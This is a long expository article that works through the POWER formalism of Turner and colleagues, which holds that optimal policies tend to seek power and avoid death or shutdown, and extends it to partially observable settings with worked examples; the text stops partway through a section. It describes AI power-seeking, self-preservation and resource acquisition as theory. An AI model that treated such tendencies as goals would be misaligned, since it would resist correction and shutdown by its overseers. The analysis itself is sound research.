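# Measures of power and optionality when an agent cannot see the whole state

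## Background: POWER in a fully observed world, and what a hidden state changes

A measure of power scores an agent's situation by how much the agent could achieve from there, whatever its goals. Having money scores high on any sensible measure because money helps with most goals, and being in a prison cell scores low. Measures of optionality, which are closely related, score a situation by how many different futures the agent can still choose between.

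Formal work on such measures grew out of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Others, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, thought this worry projected human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. They defined a quantity called POWER and proved that, under certain symmetries, the best behaviour for most goals is to keep options open. The definition and theorems below come from the paper's 2021 version.

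The proof assumes that the agent always sees the full state of its world, but hardly any real agent does. A robot's camera cannot see around corners, and a card player cannot see the other players' hands. How a partly hidden state affects the measure and the theorem is a separate problem, and studying it requires understanding the fully observed case first.

### A world with four states

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. At every step the agent sees which state it is in and picks an action. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there.

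An example is a world with four states: start, death, cherry and apple. At the start the agent has two actions. One leads to death, a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave. The other leads to cherry, where the agent can stay as long as it likes or move to apple. It cannot go back from apple.

Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about a third of its value, and at γ = 0.4, about a ten-thousandth.

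A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. From the start, policies can lead to only three outcomes: the agent dies, goes to cherry and stays, or goes to cherry and then on to apple. An optimal policy for R is one with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, and V*(s, γ) is that sum when the agent starts from state s. For every reward function in an MDP, there is a single policy that is optimal from every state. The agent can choose its action state by state without losing expected reward because it always knows which state it is in. When part of the state is hidden, the agent may not know this, and there may be no single policy that is optimal from every state.

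### The POWER formula

Some philosophers hold a "dispositional" view of power, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into arithmetic. A reward function stands in for a goal, V* measures how well the agent can achieve that goal, and so the average of V* over many reward functions measures the ability to achieve many goals. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and let E mean the average over R drawn from D. Then

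POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The subtraction and the factor in front normalise POWER. R(s) is subtracted because it is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. The remaining rewards, from the next step onwards, have weights that sum to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ cancels this sum, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards at future steps, on the same scale as the rewards.

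Let D be the distribution in which each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in death collects R(death) at every step, so V*(death) = R(death) / (1 − γ). Subtracting R(death) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(death), which averages 1/2, so death has a POWER of 1/2.

From cherry, the agent spends every later step at either cherry or apple, whichever has the higher reward. The same cancelling leaves the larger of R(cherry) and R(apple). The chance that two uniform draws both fall below x is x², so the larger one has density 2x. Its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which gives cherry a POWER of 2/3. Neither value depends on γ, but the start state's POWER rises from 2/3 when γ is close to 0 to 3/4 when γ is close to 1. An agent that cares only about the next step chooses between death and cherry, while a patient agent can also choose apple.

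Under this D, POWER is at least 1/2 in any world, since even an agent that ignores its goal averages 1/2. With four states, POWER is at most 4/5, the expected largest of four draws, and an agent reaches this maximum if it can go to any state in one step and stay there. In the paper's terms, an action "seeks" more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much. Going to cherry leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and dying leads to one with 1/2, so going to cherry is the POWER-seeking action.

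These POWER values depend on D, though. If D always assigns a reward of 1 to death and 0 to everything else, death has a POWER of 1 and cherry has a POWER of 0. A general claim that death gives less power than life therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on one choice of D.

### Counting goals: orbits and copies

Suppose death, cherry and apple have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. For each of the six possible orders, a short calculation gives the best action at the start, so we can count how often each action is best.

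| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best at γ = 0.9 | Best at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die | die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | die | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | live | live |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | live | live |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | live | die |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | live | live |

For the patient agent, four of the six orders favour staying alive. Each goal that makes death best corresponds to two goals that favour staying alive, one made by swapping the rewards of death and cherry and the other by swapping those of death and apple. Goals that favour death are coherent, but there are half as many of them.

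The impatient agent in the last column, with γ = 0.4, also chooses death in the fifth row. Apple has a reward of 10 there, but the agent must first stop at cherry, which has a reward of 0, so the detour is worth only 4 per step, against 5 for death. Death is now optimal in three of the six rows and survival in the other three. The theorem allows this tie, given its exact meaning of "most".

Turner and colleagues call the set of all permuted versions of a reward function its orbit, and the table lists one orbit. Strictly, the permutations also include the start state. If that state has a fourth, different reward, the orbit has 24 members, and for a patient enough agent 16 of them favour life, the same proportion as in the table. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit defined in the same way. An inequality holds "for most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly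 satisfy it as strictly satisfy its opposite.

To prove such a statement without listing cases, we have to compare what the two actions make available. Each policy divides the agent's discounted time among the states. When scaled to add up to one, these shares form a probability distribution over the states, called a lottery. If we leave out the first step, which every policy spends at the start, the action toward death makes only one lottery available, death for certain. The action toward cherry makes two available, cherry for certain and a mixture with weight 1 − γ on cherry and γ on apple.

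One set of lotteries contains a copy of another if some relabelling of the states turns the second set into a subset of the first. The relabelling must undo itself when applied twice, as a swap does. Here, swapping death and cherry turns "death for certain" into "cherry for certain", which is one of the cherry side's lotteries. The cherry side therefore contains a copy of the death side. The death side does not contain a copy of the cherry side, because it has only one lottery and the cherry side has two.

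Suppose some goal makes dying strictly better than anything on the cherry side. If we swap the rewards of death and cherry, staying at cherry gives the higher reward that death used to give, so living becomes strictly better. Swapping again restores the original goal, so each goal that favours death is paired with a different goal that favours living. At least as many goals therefore favour the side with more options as favour death. This holds at any discount rate, which is why the last column of the table could show a tie but not a majority for death.

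The general 2021 result has two parts. If the lotteries available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over rewards. If the lotteries behind one action contain a copy of those behind another, the first action is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent has no other way of reaching the states behind the two actions. If the side with more lotteries has one left over after the copying, and that lottery is the unique best for some goal, the same claim with the two sides swapped is false. A distribution that treats all states alike, like the uniform one above, is the only member of its orbit, so the inequality holds for that distribution itself, as in the comparison of 2/3 with 1/2.

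A companion theorem covers agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. It applies more widely because it compares only the places where the agent can end up. In Pac-Man, "game over" is a terminal state, and a player who stays alive can still end up in thousands of other places. For most reward functions, the policies that maximise average reward therefore avoid immediate death, although few of those reward functions resemble the game's score.

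Optimal policies do not always tend to move toward the state with higher POWER. In one small environment from the paper's appendix, the agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a state with a POWER of 2/3, and under uniform rewards moving to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3. The higher-POWER state offers more in the end, but for most goals the more direct route goes through the other state.

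The count treats every member of an orbit equally, but Turner and colleagues grant that some members may be far more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to write a good reward function. The copy condition is also demanding when outcomes are random, because the probabilities in the two sets of lotteries have to match exactly, and Turner and colleagues mention irregular randomness as an obstacle. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

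### Hiding the state: POMDPs and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount rate of an MDP, but the agent does not see the state. It instead receives an observation, and an observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state (in some versions, also after each action).

MIT's lecture slides *Partially observable MDPs* (2026) illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent does not know which. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears a roar from the correct side with probability q = 0.85, the signal accuracy. A single roar reveals the tiger's location if q = 1 and gives no information if q = 1/2.

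What the agent has in place of the state is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has done and observed. Bayes' rule takes the old belief b to the new one b′ after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the world moves, the factor in front weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent hears a roar from the left. The weight for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight for "right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the new belief in "left" is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85. A second roar from the left would raise it to about 0.97, while a second roar from the right would return it to 0.5. With q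 = 1/2, the belief would never change.

The agent's best action depends on its belief. If it believes the right-hand door is safe with probability 0.85, opening that door has an expected reward of 10 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = −6.5, which is worse than the reward of −1 for listening again. At 0.97, the expected reward of opening it is 6.7. With one move left, opening the door becomes better than listening when the probability rises above 0.9.

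A theorem in the same slides shows that once the agent knows its present belief, its past actions and observations add nothing to what it can predict. Beliefs can therefore serve as the states of a new process, the belief MDP. The reward of a belief is the average of the hidden states' rewards, weighted by the probabilities the belief gives them, and the chance of moving from one belief to another is the chance of the observation that causes the move. The belief MDP is fully observed, since the agent always knows what it believes, and a policy in it maps beliefs to actions. However, its state space is larger than the original one. With n hidden states, the beliefs fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, as the section *Partially Observable Decision Processes* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out.

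The 2021 theorem does not apply directly to the belief MDP. It covers finitely many states, and there is a continuum of beliefs, although in a small problem the agent may only reach a handful of them. A more serious difficulty is that the theorem permutes rewards, and rewards on beliefs cannot vary independently, because the reward of an even belief has to be the midpoint of the rewards of the two states. Suppose the beliefs "surely left", "even" and "surely right" have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. Swapping the last two rewards produces a goal that gives the highest reward to being unsure, and no reward function on the hidden states can do that. An orbit over beliefs contains many such goals. To count goals about the world, one has to permute rewards over states or outcomes, and use the beliefs only to work out which lotteries the agent can bring about.

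### Where the 2021 proof needs sight

The paper assumes full observability when it defines a policy as a function from states to actions, because an agent can follow such a policy only if it can tell the states apart. Every later definition depends on this assumption, including those of the sets of lotteries and of POWER, whose V* is the value of the best such policy.

The proofs use the assumption at one step of Lemma E.46, in the appendix. The lemma compares two actions, each of which may lead to one of several states, by the average POWER of those states. It starts by taking the best policy from each state and averaging the results. It then replaces this average with the best average result that a single policy, chosen in advance, can achieve across those states. The two averages are equal because, in an MDP, one policy is optimal from every state at once. When the resulting state is certain,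 there is nothing to average and the step is trivial.

That equality no longer holds when the agent cannot see which state it has landed in. In the tiger puzzle with a single move, an agent that sees the tiger always opens the safe door, so its best results average 10. An agent that believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door must choose one action for both cases. Opening either door averages −45 and listening gives −1, so its best average result is −1. For any reward function, the best average result cannot exceed the average of the best results. This remains true after averaging over reward functions, so hiding the state never raises POWER when the world and the goals stay the same.

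The counting part of the proof still holds when the state is hidden, because it rests on Lemma E.24, which concerns finite sets of vectors and does not depend on states, time or observation. If one set contains a copy of the other's undominated members, the expected maximum over the first set is at least as large as over the second for most distributions. This applies to any two finite sets of lotteries that a partially observing agent can bring about, if one contains such a copy of the other. Later work extended the idea from exact maximising to other decision rules. The difficulty with a hidden state is determining what the sets are and whether one still contains a copy of the other once the agent must act on beliefs.

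The 2021 paper comes closest to this problem in an appendix on agents that do not know how their world works. Some policy has a person pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that person has the power to win. The paper therefore defines a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows of. In its example, the agent can reach five terminal states, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy states scores 3/4, and one with a complete model scores 5/6. The agent that knows only the easy states gains more by moving toward the branch with two of them, while the fully informed agent gains more from the other branch, which has one easy state and the two hard ones. In this example,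 ignorance lowers the score and also changes which action keeps more options open. However, the agent lacks knowledge of the transitions, which is different from not seeing the present state, and the paper proves no ordering theorem for the variant.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real-world tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they call for further work on both. They "expect the key conclusions to generalize" but do not prove this. They also say that their results do not prove mathematically that hypothetical superintelligent systems will seek power. Alexander Turner, the lead author, has since become more sceptical on other grounds. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier post of his on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but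 practically irrelevant to alignment. He argues that reward in training mostly serves to update a network and is not the network's goal. This objection concerns the usefulness of the theorems and would apply even in a fully observed world, so it leaves open how the mathematics behaves under uncertainty.

The inequality about averages gives only part of an answer. It compares an agent that sees the state with one that doesn't, in the same place, whereas the pull toward keeping options open depends on a comparison between two actions of the same agent. Hiding the state could close the gap between those actions. Options are worth less to an agent that cannot tell which one to use, so the option-keeping action could lose much of its value, while a rival action that leads to a terminal state, where no choices remain, loses none. Hiding the state could also widen the gap, if the rival action forces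 a commitment before the agent has learned anything and the option-keeping action lets it wait for a better signal. Some measures, such as empowerment, do not average reward over goals about the state at all. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what it later senses.

Whenever a state is hidden, we can therefore ask whether hiding it raises or lowers the measure, and whether it widens or narrows the gap between the option-keeping action and the alternative.

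## A room with two unmarked doors: POWER computed over beliefs

The POWER formula carries over to an agent with a hidden state if we put its belief b where the state s stood:

POWER(b, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(b, γ) − R(b) ]

R still assigns a reward to each hidden state, so the goals do not change, and R(b) is the reward of belief b in the belief MDP. V*(b, γ) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from b using only the agent's own actions and observations. When the agent always sees the state, its belief puts probability 1 on the true state and the formula gives the original POWER. This definition extends the one from Turner and colleagues, whose theorems do not cover the extension.

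### Why the rewards belong to states

One shortcut is to give every belief in the belief MDP its own independent random reward and compute POWER as before. These rewards allow goals that no reward function on the hidden states can express, and a coin under a cup shows how much they distort the measure. The agent can lift the cup and look or leave it alone, but it cannot turn the coin over, and its belief never changes after that choice. Suppose the hidden states, heads and tails, have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. Looking doesn't change the expected reward under any goal, and the agent's POWER is 1/2.

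Suppose instead that the three beliefs "surely heads", "surely tails" and "even" have independent uniform rewards. An agent that doesn't look gets the reward for "even". An agent that looks gets, on average, the midpoint m of the other two rewards. For a fixed m, the expected maximum of m and a uniform draw is (1 + m²)/2. Since m² averages 7/24, the agent's POWER is 31/48, or about 0.65. On this measure, the agent gains power from being able to choose whether to look, even though looking has no effect on the coin.

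The extra comes from goals that violate expected utility theory, in which an uncertain prospect is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. A person might want to know how the coin landed, or prefer not to, but that wish is about the person's own mind, not the coin. Averaging over rewards on states excludes such wishes and keeps every goal that is about the world.

### The room

This example does not come from a published source, but its arithmetic can be checked by hand. An agent stands outside a room with two doors inside. It can leave, which leads to outcome A, or enter and choose a door. One door leads to outcome B and the other to outcome C, depending on a coin toss the agent did not see. The utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows these utilities, and only the final outcome counts.

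Leaving is worth 1/2 on average. If the doors have labels, the agent opens the one with the better outcome, so entering is worth 2/3 on average, the expected value of the larger of two uniform draws. If the doors have no labels, each is equally likely to lead to B or C, so either door is worth the midpoint of the two utilities. That midpoint averages 1/2, so the second option inside the room adds no value.

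Between these extremes, suppose the agent gets a hint on entering that names the door to B, correctly with probability q. If the agent prefers B it opens the door the hint names, and if it prefers C it opens the other one. In both cases it gets its preferred outcome with probability q. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3, so entering is worth

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

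on average. This gives 1/2 at q = 1/2, 7/12 at q = 3/4 and 2/3 at q = 1. These values are also the POWER of the agent's situation inside the room, at any discount rate. The next step takes the agent to an outcome that lasts for ever, so the factor in front of the formula cancels the discounted sum, as it did for cherry and apple.

Under a utility function that assigns 0.6 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.1 to C, an agent with labelled doors enters and gets 0.9. With unlabelled doors it expects only 0.5 inside, so it leaves. With a hint it expects 0.1 + 0.8q inside, so it enters if q is above 0.625.

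The share of utility functions that favour entering is also (1 + q)/3. Suppose entering is worth x under some pair of utilities for B and C. The utility of A is uniform, so it falls below x with probability x, and the share is therefore the average of x. With labelled doors, two thirds of utility functions favour entering, and with unlabelled doors, half do. The share matches the average because the distribution is uniform, and a count over the permutations of one utility function need not agree with either number. Empowerment in the same room would be measured in bits.

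### Why uncertainty lowers the value of a position

Let p be the probability the agent assigns to B being behind the left-hand door. The better choice succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the room's POWER is (1 + max(p, 1 − p))/3. Plotted against p, this is a V with its lowest point at p = 1/2. The function is convex, which means that POWER at any mixture of two beliefs is at most the same mixture of their POWER values. POWER is a convex function of the belief in every POMDP.

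A complete plan specifies what the agent should do now and after every possible sequence of observations. For a fixed reward function, the plan has an expected return from each hidden state, and its expected return from a belief b is the average of those returns weighted by b. With two hidden states, the graph of a plan's value against the belief is therefore a straight line. The MIT slides prove the general version by induction on the length of the plan.

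The optimal value at a belief is the value of the best plan there. Take two beliefs and the plan that is best at the belief halfway between them. That plan's value is linear in the belief, so its value at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two original beliefs. The best plan at each of those beliefs does at least as well there. The optimal value at the halfway point is therefore at most the average of the optimal values at the two beliefs, and the same argument works for any other mixture.

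*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Sondik (1971) and Smallwood and Sondik (1973) with showing that the optimal value over any finite number of steps is a convex function of the belief, made of finitely many straight pieces. With discounting, these values approach the infinite-horizon value as the number of steps grows. A limit of convex functions is convex, so the infinite-horizon value is also convex, though it may have infinitely many pieces.

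Averaging over reward functions preserves convexity, because a weighted average of convex functions is convex. Subtracting R(b) also preserves it, because R(b) is linear in b. POWER is therefore convex in the belief for every distribution D with bounded rewards.

### Merging states never adds POWER

The earlier inequality, that hiding the state never raises POWER, also follows from convexity. A belief is a mixture of certainties, so its POWER is at most the average POWER of those certainties, weighted by the belief's probabilities. An agent that sees every state has at least as much POWER as one that is certain of the current state but may not see later ones. The POWER of a belief is therefore at most the weighted average POWER of its possible states, computed for an agent that always sees the state.

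In *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) work out the size of the loss for a single goal and a single decision. The loss is the difference between the best result an agent could achieve if it saw the full state and the best it can achieve from its observations. It is zero exactly when one action is optimal in every state the agent considers possible. For example, an agent that doesn't know which of two roads is icy loses nothing if it should take the train in either case.

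For two actions, they give an exact formula. Let δ be the difference between the costs of the two actions, which varies with the hidden state. The loss is then

½ × ( E|δ| − |E δ| )

where E averages over the belief. If δ has the same sign in every possible state, the two terms are equal and the loss is zero. In the room, the difference between the doors is d or −d, where d is the gap between the utilities of B and C. With no hint, these cancel and the loss is half of d. The gap between two uniform draws averages 1/3, so the average loss is 1/6, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. With a hint of accuracy q, the loss is (1 − q)d, or (1 − q)/3 on average, and taking this from 2/3 gives (1 + q)/3 again.

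### Free information never lowers POWER

Before an agent receives a signal, it can list the beliefs it might hold afterwards and their probabilities. The average of those beliefs, weighted by probability, is its present belief. In the tiger puzzle, an agent with a belief of 0.5 will move to 0.85 or 0.15 after one roar, each with probability 1/2, and their average is 0.5. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average never exceeds the average of the function. The optimal value is convex in the belief, so the average value after the signal is at least the value before it. This matches the intuition that an agent that gets a signal without losing any reward can always ignore it. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) uses convexity and Jensen's inequality in its appendix to prove that a method of approximating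 POMDP values never underestimates them.

A signal is "free" here only if it doesn't use up time or resources, change the state, or alter how anyone else treats the agent. The agent must also update its belief correctly.

The inequality holds for the average over possible signals, but a particular signal can lower POWER. Suppose the agent in the room gets a hint with q = 0.85, which raises its POWER from 0.5 to about 0.62. If a second, independent hint of the same accuracy contradicts the first, the agent's belief returns to 50/50 and its POWER falls back to 0.5. If the second hint agrees, its POWER rises to about 0.66. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 0.62, so the second hint doesn't raise average POWER. This is because it can leave the agent undecided but can't make it switch doors. A third hint could make it switch, and would raise the average to about 0.65.

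The tiger puzzle has the opposite pattern. Information is valuable only if it can change what the agent does, and in the MIT slides' undiscounted version, that depends on how many moves the agent has. With two moves, a single roar is not enough to make opening a door worthwhile, so the best expected total reward is −2, from listening twice. With three moves, two matching roars are enough, and the best expected total rises to 2.74.

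### Gathering information as power-seeking

If Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER-seeking is applied to beliefs instead of states, an action that gives the agent a free signal always seeks at least as much POWER as the same action without the signal. Reading the labels in the two-door room raises the agent's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, although it makes no new door available.

A measure that averaged POWER over the possible true states would miss the value of gaining information. The MIT slides include a problem in which a robot comes to a T-junction with a reward of +100 on one side and −100 on the other, and a map elsewhere in the corridor shows which side is which. The slides also describe a planning shortcut, QMDP, which assumes that the agent will see the full state from the next step onwards. A robot that plans this way has no reason to go to the map, because it expects to learn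 the same information anyway. Averaging POWER over the possible states has the same flaw, since the score doesn't change when the robot reads the map, whereas POWER computed over beliefs rises.

On the dispositional view, it is reasonable to count looking at a street sign as power-seeking, along with seizing a bank, because someone who knows which door is which can achieve more goals than someone who doesn't. This may seem to make the term too broad, but Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative, so an action seeks more or less power than another, and there is no threshold above which it becomes alarming. A tendency to seek POWER therefore includes a tendency to investigate, and investigating alone is weak evidence of whether an agent will also take resources.

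Information can raise POWER even if getting it lowers expected utility for most goals. Suppose a guide can tell the agent which door leads to B, but using the guide subtracts 0.15 from the agent's final utility. Entering is then worth 2/3 − 0.15, or about 0.517 on average, against 0.5 without the guide. For a given utility function, however, the answer is worth half the gap between B and C, so the guide is worth using only if the gap is more than 0.3. Two uniform draws differ by more than 0.3 with probability 0.7², or 0.49. The average is still higher with the guide because the gap is very large for some of this minority of goals. Turner and colleagues describe this as a difference between the mean and the median, since POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values, while the probability that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

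### Two actions can lose different amounts

Two positions can both lose POWER when the state is hidden, so the general facts about one position do not settle how the two compare. The table gives three comparisons, calculated the same way as the room example. Each outcome has an independent, uniformly distributed utility. "Shuffled" means that a hidden random draw, with all orders equally likely, has decided which door or path leads where.

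| First option | Second option | POWER if the agent sees the state | POWER if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shuffled doors | Leaving, with one outcome | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Three paths, two of them shuffled | Two shuffled doors | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.65 and 0.50 |
| Three shuffled doors | Two labelled doors | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.67 |

In the first row, hiding the state removes the advantage of the option with more outcomes. In the second row, both options lose POWER, but the one with fewer outcomes loses more, so the gap grows from about 0.08 to about 0.15. An agent on the three paths can still take the path that the shuffle does not affect. Its POWER is 31/48, the same as in the faulty calculation for the coin, because it has the same choice between one uniform draw and the midpoint of two others. In the third row, the action that is more POWER-seeking for a sighted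 agent is less POWER-seeking for an unsighted one.

The formula from Meng and colleagues explains these differences. An option loses POWER only to the extent that its best use depends on what the agent cannot see, and the number of outcomes alone does not determine that. Knowing only that each loss is at least zero is not enough to tell which of two losses is larger. The comparison changes again if the agent can wait for information before committing.

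### What an agent must know to be competent at many goals

POWER assumes that an agent makes the best use of its beliefs. In a separate line of work, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that does well at many goals must have learned a model of its environment, which its behaviour encodes. The goals are sequences of events to bring about, sometimes with alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer, and its choice shows which it is more likely to manage.

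The proof turns such choices into a measurement. To find the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, one gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. It must try the action n times and either succeed at most k times or succeed more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative. Repeating the query for every k shows where its choice flips, and the flip lies near the typical number of successes. If the true probability is P, the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

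√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 1/2 and n = 101, this is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for an agent with δ = 1/2. Richens and colleagues proved that no such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Their main theorem assumes a fully observed environment, and they named partial observability as an open question.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies what an agent must know by having it bet on its future observations. The agent bets for or against some event appearing in its observations after a given sequence of actions. If its bets do nearly as well on average as the best possible ones, it must rarely bet the wrong way on events that are far from a coin flip. It must also remember the information it needs to bet well. Suppose the agent in the room gets a hint with q = 3/4 and then bets on whether the left-hand door will show B.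 The best bettor wins three times in four. An agent that forgets the hint wins half the time, or a third less often, and Nayebi's theorem on memory shows that a third is the smallest possible shortfall for such an agent.

These bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that two environments with different probabilities can have the same best bet every time. To recover the probabilities themselves, one must offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the estimates have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05. The conclusion also covers only what the bets test. Meng and colleagues give a case with two actions, where each goal is to land as close as possible to a target point in a plane.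 Three numbers computed from the agent's observations are enough to pick the better action for every target.

Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* reaches a similar conclusion about observations, assuming one can reset the environment and replay the agent's history, at least approximately. Cifuentes (2026) instead recovers the transition probabilities of the hidden states themselves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. His theorem requires an agent with δ below 1/2, because a less reliable agent could choose between the two alternatives at random. It also requires an environment in which every state can be reached from every other. This excludes the room, where no door leads back, and any world with a terminal state such as death or shutdown, although keeping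 options open matters most in these worlds.

Cifuentes's result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which he calls somewhat counterintuitive. This is because his goals have no deadline and no discounting. An agent that wanders at random will eventually try the action in question n times, so it never needs to know where it is. Its only real decision is the first move, for which it needs to know the odds. He notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false. The goals also refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent whose observations never change could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind them.

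## A webcam agent whose utility depends on what it observes

The 2021 theorem did not apply directly to beliefs because there are infinitely many of them and their rewards cannot vary independently. In August 2021 Turner avoided both problems by making the agent's utility depend on everything it observes over a fixed number of steps, regardless of the hidden state. He had expected it to be hard to go beyond MDPs, but he worked out the basics in half an hour of conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. He concluded that the theorems did not depend on MDPs. They apply whenever an agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes and maximises expected utility.

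At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, which has probability

E(oₜ | a₁o₁ … aₜ)

given everything that has happened so far. There is no state in this description. Any POMDP with a fixed starting belief produces such an E, because the probability of the next observation is the denominator P(o | a, b) in Bayes' rule, where b is the belief that the history so far has produced. After T steps the episode ends, and a utility function u assigns a number to the complete observation history o₁…o_T. If there are finitely many possible observations, there are finitely many histories, and each can have any utility.

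A lottery is then a list of probabilities, one for each history, and its expected utility is the sum of each probability times the utility of that history, written a·u. Let A be the set of lotteries available after some first action and C the set of all lotteries the agent can bring about. For a distribution D over utility functions, Turner defines the optimality probability of A relative to C as

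p(A ≥ C) = P( max over a in A of a·u ≥ max over c in C of c·u ), with u drawn from D.

This is the chance that the first action begins some optimal plan. The formula does not depend on how much of the world the agent can see.

### Counting the histories

Turner's example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image of n × n pixels through a webcam. At each step it picks a pixel, and that pixel flips in the next image. If it picks pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it picks pixel 2, it can go on flipping pixels until the end.

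Only one observation history is open to the agent after pixel 1. After pixel 2 it has T − 1 choices left, each between n² pixels, and different sequences of choices always produce different sequences of images. The number of histories open to it is therefore

N = (n²)^(T−1)

With a 100 × 100 image and 50 steps, N is 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶.

Now take any utility function that gives every history a different value. Across the permuted versions in its orbit, the highest utility among these N + 1 histories falls on each of them equally often. It falls on the death history in one version out of every N + 1, so the share of versions that favour pixel 2 is

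N / (N + 1)

If some histories have equal utilities, at least this share still favours pixel 2 or is indifferent. Turner derives the bound from a more general rule he calls a scaling law. If one set of lotteries contains k separate copies of another, then for every utility function, at least k/(k + 1) of its versions favour the larger set or are indifferent. In the webcam world, swapping the death history with any of the N others gives a copy.

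The scaling law also covers milder losses of control. Suppose picking pixel 1 doesn't kill the agent but leaves it able to flip only the first two pixels. It can then bring about 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) histories. The set of histories available after picking pixel 2 has room for about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ copies of that smaller set (Turner's rounding gives 10¹⁸²), so nearly every version still favours pixel 2.

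A related effect occurs in chess, where an engine that scores positions at random tends to beat a copy of itself that searches fewer moves ahead. The engine that searches further picks moves that leave it more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions at its end is more likely to contain an extreme score.

### Three kinds of goal

The size of the tendency depends on what the utility function can refer to. Turner compares three cases, using a four-pixel image and the same 50 steps. When utility depends on the observation history, there is one possible history after pixel 1 and 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, after pixel 2.

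In the second case, utility may also depend on the agent's own actions. A dead agent can still choose pixels to flip. Its choices don't change the images, but they do produce different action-observation histories, so there are 4⁴⁹ possible histories after pixel 1, as many as after pixel 2. Because the tree of possibilities has the same number of branches at every point, everything after pixel 1 can be swapped with everything after pixel 2. This swap pairs each version of a utility function that favours one of the two actions with a version that favours the other, so the tendency disappears. Goals of this kind can make any behaviour optimal, because a utility function can give 1 to the histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. Turner says that optimal behaviour for a typical goal of this kind would look like random twitching.

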